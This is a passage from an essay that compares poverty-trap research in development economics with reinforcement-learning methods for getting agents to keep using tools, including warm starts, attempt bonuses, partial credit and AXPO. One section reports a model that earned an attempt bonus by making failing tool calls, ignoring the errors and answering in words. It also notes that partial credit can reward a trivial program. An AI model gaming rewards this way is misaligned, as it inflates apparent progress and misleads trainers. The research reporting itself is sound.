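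The sources of the extra income changed over time. At first it came mainly from the animals. By the third year, households in the programme were also earning more from small businesses such as petty trade, and by the seventh year these businesses brought in $68 a month more than in the comparison group. Wages made no difference in the first three years, but by the seventh they added at least another $76 a month, largely because of family members who had migrated for work. Migrants from these households stayed away longer, more often went beyond Kolkata, the nearest big city, and earned more.

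The programme seems to have helped households take advantage of a growing economy. They did not simply cross a threshold in livestock and then live off their herds. The animals may have paid for a business, and the business for a longer journey to a better job. Or the programme may have made people better informed or more confident. Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma can't tell which of these explanations is right.

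They also caution that ten years of gains may not prove an escape from a trap. A gap that grows and then holds is consistent with an escape, but the comparison households more than doubled their consumption over the decade and may eventually catch up, as in the last row of the first table. There are already some signs of this. Between the seventh and tenth years, the effect on food security fell by about two thirds and the effect on assets by more than half, although part of the latter decline came from families moving into paid work.

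The programme's benefits covered its costs by the fourth year and were 379% of its costs by the tenth, so it can be a good use of money even if it didn't break a poverty trap.

### Seven years in Tigray

The Ethiopian trial initially had the strongest results of the six. It covered 925 households in the Tigray region that were already in a government food-for-work scheme, and 458 of them won a place in the programme by public lottery. Most chose sheep, goats or oxen. After three years, the winners consumed 18% more per person than the comparison households, but after seven years they consumed only 9% more.

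The gap in wealth also narrowed. Barker and colleagues measured it in standard deviations, a unit based on how much households differed at the start, and it fell from 0.95 in the third year to 0.43 in the seventh. Between those years, wealth grew by 0.12 in the programme group and by 0.64 in the comparison group. The programme households' animals were worth about $2,450 in both years, and the comparison households had acquired more animals of their own. The share of comparison households in which everyone got enough to eat every day rose from 34% before the programme to 83% in the seventh year.

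Barker and colleagues conclude that the programme sped up growth that would have happened anyway. They found no sign that the comparison households had caught up by benefiting from their neighbours' gains. Those living close to programme households owned less livestock, perhaps because they had to share the pasture.

The result is strong evidence against a trap that held most of these households between 2010 and 2017, but there may have been one earlier. Rising casual earnings can remove a threshold, so a household trapped in 2005 might have been free by 2015. Nobody can now learn much from a longer follow-up, because war broke out in Tigray in 2020.

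It is puzzling that the gap grew in India but shrank in Ethiopia, since poor households in both places were getting richer without help. Barker and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that few people migrate from Tigray, so households there could not turn early gains into better jobs elsewhere. The second is that every household selected in Ethiopia took part, while about half of those selected in India refused, and these may have been the ones with least to gain.

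### Cash for young people in Uganda

In 2008, the Ugandan government gave thousands of young people about 400 US dollars each to start a skilled trade. Blattman, Fiala and Martinez (2020), in *The Long-Term Impacts of Grants on Poverty*, report that after four years the grants had raised the amount recipients worked by 17% and their earnings by 38%. After nine years, these gains had disappeared. Recipients had stopped expanding their businesses, and people without grants had caught up through their own businesses and casual work.

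This looks like a transient trap, but when Fiala, Rose and colleagues (2025, *Timing matters*) surveyed the same people after twelve years, during the COVID-19 lockdowns, they found that the grants were again raising employment and income, though only for men. They found no effect on food security.

The researchers had planned to compare men and women, according to an earlier version of the paper, *The (very) long-run impacts of cash grants during a crisis* (2023). A difference that appears in only one sex could still be a fluke, but that is less likely than if they had looked for it afterwards. A trade may pay little more than casual labour in ordinary times but provide a steadier income in a crisis. If so, the grant had a lasting benefit that the nine-year survey of incomes could not detect. Fiala and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that the effect researchers find can depend on when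 they survey people.

### Loans and the distance to a threshold

A loan too small to help one household may be enough for another that starts closer to the threshold. In the business example, a loan of 60 is enough for a household with 190 but not for one with 100. Ignoring interest, the household that started with 190 has 295 a year later, after repaying the loan, and no longer needs credit.

An experiment in Hyderabad, India, fits this pattern. Microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor people, entered some neighbourhoods before others, in a random order. According to VoxEU's *How microfinance can help entrepreneurs escape poverty trap*, the average effects over the first four years were modest, with more new businesses but little change in consumption. *Can Microfinance Unlock a Poverty Trap for Some Entrepreneurs?* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2019) looks separately at people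 who were already running a business before the lenders arrived. Six years on, those in the neighbourhoods with earlier access had 35% more business assets and twice the revenue of similar people elsewhere, while people who had not already been running a business gained almost nothing from earlier access.

An earlier version of the study, *Do Credit Constraints Limit Entrepreneurship?* (2018), notes that the gains were also still there two years after microfinance had left the city. If the loans had only been paying for more stock, the gains should have shrunk once people repaid them.

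The researchers explain this with a model in which talented people can either run a simple business that soon stops growing or pay a fixed cost for a more productive one. A small loan can be enough to move people who are talented but poor into the more productive business. But the experiment randomised access to loans, not who already had a business, so it can't separate the effect of talent from the effect of being far below the threshold for the more productive business. People without a business may have been too poor for a small loan to help, though a larger push might have worked, or they may have been better off in other work, in which case no loan would have helped.

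### Assets with and without support

The six-country trial tested whether the whole package works, not which parts are necessary. In Ghana, researchers also gave some households goats without the training and other support, and gave others only a way to save. Neither produced the gains of the full programme, and Karlan and colleagues note that the goats alone had no long-run effect.

This counts against the simplest version of the threshold theory, in which poor people already know how to use an asset and lack only the means to buy it. The theory could still be right, because the goats alone may have been too small a push. A hungry household may also sell or eat an animal before it earns anything, unless the household gets food or cash in the meantime.

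Other trials cast doubt on whether the asset is needed. Karlan and colleagues cite Bossuroy and colleagues (2022), who found that a programme with strong psychological and social support but no large cash grant did about as well as the full version. They also cite Mahmud and Riley (2025), who got strong results from a programme that served whole villages and focused on saving and changing behaviour, with only token transfers. If people can make similar progress without a large transfer, a lack of capital can't have been the only thing holding them back.

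Lighter packages have produced less dramatic results. In rural Ethiopia, *Can a light touch graduation model enhance livelihood outcomes* (2023) tested a transfer of $374, in cash or poultry, along with training and savings groups. Three years after the start, households had somewhat more assets and savings. This is encouraging for a cheaper programme, but the larger Ethiopian programme also looked successful after three years, so the result doesn't show that the gains will last.

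### Pushing whole countries

The economist Jeffrey Sachs made the best-known modern case for a big push. In *Ending Africa's Poverty Trap* (2004), he and his colleagues argued that people in much of tropical Africa were too poor to save enough even to replace worn-out equipment and keep up with population growth, so capital per person fell and incomes stagnated. Sachs proposed a large, temporary increase in aid to pay for roads, clinics, schools, fertiliser and much else at once, until people were rich enough to save for themselves.

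William Easterly tested this account in *Reliving the 1950s* (2006) and, like Kraay and McKenzie later, found that the poorest countries had not stagnated. Between 1950 and 2001, the poorest fifth grew by about 1.6% a year, almost as fast as the rest. Easterly also looked for countries that had suddenly moved from stagnation to steady growth, as they should after a successful push. Such take-offs were rare, mostly Asian, and not closely associated with aid or investment. These findings are good evidence against a trap that holds poor countries in general, but weaker evidence about any one country. They also can't show what a push of the size Sachs had in mind would have done, because no donor had tried one.

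The Millennium Villages Project was a small-scale attempt at such a push. From 2005 to 2015, it paid for improvements in farming, health, education and infrastructure at sites in ten African countries. Donors had not chosen the sites at random, so Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues (2018), whose team included Sachs, selected similar villages afterwards and compared them with the project villages in 2015. The project villages did better on 30 of 40 measures, especially in farming and health. They owned more assets, but their poverty, as measured by consumption, was not clearly lower. In a separate evaluation in northern Ghana, Masset and colleagues (2020) found small effects overall and none on poverty, child mortality or undernutrition.

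These results count against the hope that ten years of combined investment would lift villages onto a new path. They don't show whether the gains would last, because Mitchell and colleagues surveyed the villages in the project's final year, when its spending had only just stopped. The project also couldn't test Sachs's argument about whole economies, because it covered only a few villages. A village with a new road still depends on national markets, and if factories need customers in other industries, a local push may fail even if a national one would succeed.

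### Size, duration and content

The size of the push did not decide whether it lasted, since the Ethiopian programme gave households more than the Indian one but did not outlast it. The assets cost $1,228 per household in Ethiopia, the most of the six countries, and $437 in India, the least. Local prices exaggerate the difference, but the Ethiopian transfer was still larger when measured in goats, at about 8 compared with 6.5 in India. Size may still matter within one place, where households face the same prices and opportunities. To find out, researchers would have to give similar households different amounts, as in the Egyptian trial described earlier, and follow them for much longer than three years.

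Longer support doesn't explain the difference either, since coaching lasted longer in Ethiopia (24 months) than in India (18 months). Whether support lasts until the asset begins to earn money probably matters more. A petty trader earns money within days, but a cow may bring in nothing for months. Bandhan therefore paid households a weekly allowance for 30 weeks if they chose goats and 40 weeks if they chose cows.

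The difference between the two countries may instead come from what households could do next. Indian families moved from keeping animals to trade and then to jobs in distant cities, while those in Tigray mostly stayed with farming and livestock, which their neighbours could take up too. A push may therefore last longer where it leads to work that others can't easily take up. This is still a guess, because there are only two long follow-ups of this kind.

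Aid can be worth giving even if its benefits fade. Barker and colleagues estimated that the Ethiopian programme's benefits would come to 97% of its costs even if the gains shrank to nothing over about 16 years. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 42% to 236%, and it counts only consumption. A donor could reasonably pay for several better years without believing that the household would stay better off.

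## What a push looks like in agent training

Trainers can help an idle agent by teaching it the skill beforehand, rewarding it for trying, or giving it easier tasks or more practice. To learn whether the effect lasts, they have to withdraw the help and continue ordinary training, because ordinary training led the agent to stop trying. Testing the finished model isn't enough, because it is no longer learning and so can't go back to doing nothing.

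### A warm start and a bonus

Su and colleagues tested a warm start and an attempt bonus, separately and together. Their agent was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images and videos. It had one tool that enlarges part of an image and another that selects up to eight frames from a sixteen-frame video. Before training, the model used a tool in about 20% of its answers. Those answers were right only 23.2% of the time, compared with 49.5% when the model reasoned in words alone. About two in five of the answers that used a tool hit a tool error.

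They call the problem a "learning trap" and blame it on both clumsy attempts and the many training questions that don't need a tool, which let the model raise its reward without learning to use one.

The warm start trained the model on 7,500 worked solutions, of which 5,500 used the tools and 2,000 used only words. Some of the solutions deliberately included a mistake, such as enlarging the wrong part of a picture, and then corrected it. This training raised tool use to about 55%. The table shows what happened next, with scores averaged over four tests of image and video questions.

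| Training | Tool use during reinforcement learning | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 70.9 |
| Warm start only | – | 70.1 |
| Bonus, no warm start | fell from about 20% to zero | 75.2 |
| Warm start, no bonus | fell from about 55% to zero in 240 steps | 75.0 |
| Warm start and bonus | dipped, stalled, then rose to about 80% | 77.5 |

Leaving out either kind of help lowered the score by about 2.5 points, so the models that stopped using their tools did worse than they could have. But the tools account for less than half of the total improvement, since even the models that stopped using them gained more than 4 points over the original. Su and colleagues report only one result for each setting, and results can vary between training runs.

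The bonus depends on how often the model already uses tools. The model writes eight answers to each question, and if a share u of them use a tool, each of those answers earns an extra

$$\alpha\,\max(H-u,\,0), \qquad \alpha = 0.5,\; H = 0.3.$$

A right answer earns 1 point. An answer that uses a tool earns a bonus of 0.0875 if none of the other seven answers to the same question use one, and 0.025 if one other does. The bonus is zero once three of the eight use a tool, so it phases out separately for each question as tool use rises. A penalty of 0.05 for each tool call after the first discourages the model from making many calls in one answer.

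The small size of the bonus helps explain why the model also needed a warm start. The run without a warm start apparently kept the bonus, but the untrained model's tool-using answers earned about 0.26 points less on average than its other answers, three times the largest possible bonus. Even with the bonus, using tools would have lowered the model's expected reward on most questions.

With both kinds of help, tool use fell for the first 50 steps and then stayed level for about 150. Using a tool still earned less reward than reasoning in words, but the bonus kept the model practising. After about 200 steps, using tools began to earn more, and use rose to about 80%. The bonus stops at 30%, so most of that rise happened without it. If Su and colleagues had removed the bonus at step 150, they might have concluded that it didn't work, and aid programmes face the same risk of being stopped too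 early.

The bonus also has to start before the model stops using tools, because it doesn't apply to questions where all eight answers avoid them. If each answer has a 20% chance of using a tool, at least one of the eight will do so on 83% of questions. At a rate of 1%, that share falls to 8%, and at 0.1% it falls to less than 1%. A bonus that could have prevented a collapse might therefore take a very long time to reverse one.

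### Paying for useless calls

An attempt bonus can also lead a model to use tools more without using them well. In another run, Su and colleagues left the corrected mistakes out of the warm start but kept the bonus. Tool use rose at first, but so did the share of tool calls that failed. The model often ignored the error message and worked out the answer in words, so it received both the bonus for calling the tool and the reward for a correct answer.

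This model averaged 72.9 on the four tests, about 2 points less than the models that had stopped using tools. It is like a protected industry that collects its subsidy without becoming competitive. A trainer who measured only the attempt rate would have thought the push was working, and the rate of failed calls would have been a better warning sign.

One possible remedy is to give the bonus only when the answer is right. Ma and colleagues added 0.1 points to right answers that used a zoom tool. They tested this on Qwen2.5-VL, which had not been trained with the tool before, and on Qwen3-VL, which had. The bonus made Qwen2.5-VL zoom more often, both on questions it couldn't answer without the tool and on questions it could. Zooming therefore corrected more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones. The bonus made little difference to Qwen3-VL.

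Such a bonus can be expected to cause some extra harm. With a bonus of 0.1 points, zooming earns more points on average whenever accuracy with the tool is more than 91% of accuracy without it. Suppose a model would be right 90% of the time unaided and 83% after zooming. It earns an average of 0.90 points by answering directly and 0.913 by zooming, so training encourages it to zoom even though this makes it wrong more often.

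Ordinary training made zooming less harmful even without a warm start or a bonus. Over 1,600 steps, the share of Qwen2.5-VL's otherwise right answers that zooming spoiled fell from about 40% to 4%, while the share of otherwise wrong answers that it corrected rose from about 10% to 13%. If these rates applied to every question, zooming each time would have lowered accuracy by about 14 points before training and raised it by about 2 points afterwards, which puts the tool past its break-even point.

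Su and colleagues started from the same 7-billion-parameter model but got very different results. The choice of training questions may explain the difference. About four fifths of Ma and colleagues' questions came from collections of mostly high-resolution images, which they chose to encourage zooming. Su and colleagues blamed their trap partly on questions that didn't need a tool. If this explanation is right, a trainer might avoid some traps just by choosing questions on which the tool is useful.

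A bonus may lead a model to zoom in more often, but the model also has to learn where to zoom and how to use the enlarged image. Ma and colleagues examined difficult questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and also got wrong when the tool was available. In a sample of 100 answers where the model hadn't zoomed, they judged that it should have done so in 82. In the 99 answers where it had zoomed, it chose the wrong area 52 times and misread the right area 37 times. In the other 10, the detail was still too hard to make out.

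### Tasks that no attempt solves

An attempt bonus doesn't help a model that already tries every time but always fails. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing when all its answers earn zero, so this one is as stuck as a model that never tries.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, created this situation with a route-finding puzzle. Ten branches, each ten points long, ran out from a central point, and a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had to give the route from the centre to the end of one branch. Its success rate stayed at zero under ordinary training and under three methods meant to make better use of rare successes.

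One of these methods, VinePPO, rewards individual steps. It estimates a step's value by completing the solution several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. None of the completions succeeded, so VinePPO valued every step at zero.

Another method uses a different model to complete the solutions. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two helper models, which could solve about 65% and 85% of the puzzles. The helpers distinguished good steps from bad ones, but the learner often ended up repeating characters or words until it ran out of space. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers worked too differently from the learner.

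A third method encourages variety by rewarding a model for getting at least one of several answers right. But when nearly every answer is wrong, it makes very large adjustments against the failures, and this too led to meaningless repetition. Keeping the model closer to its original version made training stable, but the model still learned nothing.

The model learned to solve the large puzzles when half of the training puzzles were easier ones with five branches of five points, even though it used the same algorithm that had failed before. One of the helper models had trained only on these smaller puzzles and still solved about 65% of the large ones, which shows that much of the skill carried over.

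But the easier puzzles helped only if they required the right skill. When puzzles had only two branches, the model often explored two branches and then gave up, which was useless when there were ten. When branches were only two points long, it learned to look up the answer without searching. In both cases it mastered the easy half of the training puzzles and none of the hard half. Mixing all four sizes worked, so a trainer may not need to know in advance which puzzles will help. However, Prakash and Buvanesh tested only one small model on one kind of puzzle, and harder subjects may not divide as neatly into levels of difficulty.

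In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) got past zero reward by giving partial credit. They asked Qwen3-4B to write programs in an unfamiliar language to sort robots by their strips of coloured tape. In one group of problems, a program had to accept every robot whose tape contained a certain pattern and reject the rest. The original model made 128 attempts at each test problem, and none passed all the test cases.

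When Sun and colleagues rewarded only programs that passed every test case, training made no progress. When they instead rewarded the share of test cases passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no fully correct programs. But when they used partial credit as a warm-up and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

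A small increase in the success rate can make a big difference at this stage. Each training step produced 768 programs. If one in 100,000 were fully correct, there would be about one success every 130 steps. At a success rate of 0.5%, there would be almost four per step. The warm-up only needs to make the model succeed often enough for the ordinary reward to reinforce its successes.

It also makes sense to eventually withdraw partial credit. If half the robots in the test cases should be rejected, a program that rejects all of them gets half the credit without solving anything. This is a kind of idle option, and it earns nothing under the all-or-nothing reward.

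Rewards for partial progress worked for Sun and colleagues but failed for Prakash and Buvanesh because the rewards were calculated differently. Sun and colleagues could reward a partly correct program even when no program was fully correct, while the step rewards in VinePPO depended on at least some complete solutions being right. A reward for partial progress can therefore start learning only if it measures progress directly and doesn't depend on a fully correct solution.

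Partial credit has limits too. On a harder group of robot problems, the share of test cases passed rose a little and then stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Sun and colleagues also tried training on easier problems instead of giving partial credit. After some basic problems, the model practiced either matching patterns or comparing numbers. The two kinds of problem were about equally hard, but only matching patterns prepared the model for the target task. This agrees with Prakash and Buvanesh's finding that an easier task has to teach a skill that the harder task requires.

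They also tried to shorten the 450-step wait. Showing the model its own earlier successes made the sudden rise come sooner, but the model then took longer to reach its best performance. Adding information about failed test cases also made the rise come sooner, but it made training less stable.

### More practice where attempts go wrong

Some agents keep using their tools during training but don't get much better at using them. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (Kang, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports this in models that could run Python code, search the web or zoom in on an image. After a warm start, the models used a tool in about 27% of their attempts. During GRPO training, the rate stayed between 20% and 35%.

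The tool attempts provided little training signal for GRPO. On about 40% of the questions where a model tried a tool, every attempt with a tool was wrong, compared with about 25% for attempts without one. If all the tool attempts on a question failed but reasoning alone succeeded, GRPO discouraged tool use. If every attempt failed, the question provided no training signal.

Their method, AXPO, repeats only the part most likely to have gone wrong. When every tool attempt at a question fails, it keeps the reasoning that led to a tool call and regenerates the call and the rest of the answer four times. If any of these new attempts succeeds, training rewards the earlier reasoning as well. AXPO starts with the calls where the model's confidence was lowest, and adds at most 25% to the number of attempts.

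Suppose a model uses a tool in 30% of its attempts and succeeds in 10% of those. Four new attempts have an 11% chance of including at least one successful tool use. Four attempts that restart from a tool call have a 34% chance, if the reasoning before the call is of average quality. Real cases are harder, because AXPO restarts only on questions where tool use has already failed. It found a successful attempt for about 12% of these questions at each training step.

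Tool use rose by 28 percentage points over the whole of training. The table compares AXPO with other methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, with results averaged over four tests. All the methods began with the same warm start.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.9% |
| GRPO with a penalty for using tools | 46.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for using tools | 50.8% |
| GRPO with twice as many attempts | 52.4% |
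| AXPO | 53.9% |

The bonus made the model slightly worse, while AXPO improved it without rewarding tool use. AXPO also did better than doubling the number of attempts, so most of the benefit came from where it added practice. Across a wider set of nine tests, AXPO raised accuracy only modestly, from 60.5% to 62.3%, with most of the gain on questions about fine visual detail.

A cruder way to add practice is to force the agent to act. Shahid (2026), in *The Agency Circuit*, did this with an agent that had to cross a simulated grid to reach a goal. The agent lost points for every move inside a square trap at the centre, and ordinary agents got stuck there. Shahid added a network that used the agent's last 50 moves to predict how badly the next 20 would go, and called this prediction a measure of helplessness. When the measure was high and the agent was inside the trap, the system replaced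 the agent's chosen move with a random one, at most about once every ten moves.

The agent with this system usually reached the goal, while an ordinary agent and one that earned extra reward for curiosity almost never did. Success fell when Shahid set the helplessness threshold very low, so that the system intervened too often, which suggests that timing matters. But the comparison is unequal, because Shahid told the system where the trap was. An agent that explored more inside that area might have escaped too. The experiment also doesn't show whether random moves would help in a task that takes skill, where most random actions achieve nothing.

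### Whether effort outlasts the help

The table shows what each method changed and what happened once the help stopped.

| Help | What it changed | After the help stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start (Su and colleagues) | starting skill and attempt rate | tool use fell from about 55% to zero |
| Warm start (Kang and colleagues) | starting skill and attempt rate | tool use stayed at 20% to 35% |
| Attempt bonus (Su and colleagues) | payoff of trying | tool use rose to about 80%, but the bonus could return |
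| Bonus for right answers with a tool (Ma and colleagues) | payoff of trying | no test |
| Partial credit (Sun and colleagues) | payoff of partly right answers | success rose to nearly 100% |
| Easier problems first (Sun and colleagues) | task difficulty | success continued to rise after one sequence but not the other |
| Easier puzzles mixed in (Prakash and Buvanesh) | task difficulty | no test, as the easier puzzles stayed in |
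| Repeated tool calls (Kang and colleagues) | amount of practice | more tool use in final tests, but no further training |
| Forced moves (Shahid) | amount of practice | no test |

The best evidence that a push can have a lasting effect comes from partial credit. Sun and colleagues withdrew it completely, and nearly all of the improvement in fully correct programs came afterwards. But if their model could have earned even a small reward by declining to write a program, it might have stopped trying during the 450 steps when it almost always failed.

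The two warm starts had different results, and it isn't clear why. Kang and colleagues used more than eight times as many worked solutions as Su and colleagues. Their tools included web search, which can supply facts that reasoning alone can't, and their instructions required the model to use tools in certain situations. Any of these differences could have kept the model using tools.

Su and colleagues' bonus comes close to a successful one-time push, because most of the rise in tool use happened without the bonus. But they never removed the rule that would have restarted it if tool use on a question fell below 30%. A household that could count on another cow whenever its herd got too small might also keep its herd, but this wouldn't show that it could manage without the guarantee.

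A trainer could settle this with the kind of test described earlier for identical copies. The trainer would save Su and colleagues' model at, say, steps 100, 200 and 300, remove the bonus permanently, and continue ordinary training for well over 240 steps. If tool use disappeared in every copy, the bonus would be a form of regular support that the trainer would have to keep providing. The trainer should also measure accuracy, because tool use sometimes falls while accuracy rises.

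Later training on unrelated material would be a harder test, because the model might forget how to use its tools, but none of these experiments included it. Removing the idle option, as in the confidence-report method described earlier, would not necessarily prevent this forgetting, because an agent that must try every time still practises only while its training includes the task.

These experiments would be quick compared with research on poverty. Su and colleagues' reinforcement learning took 20 hours, while economists had to wait ten years to learn how the households in West Bengal had fared.
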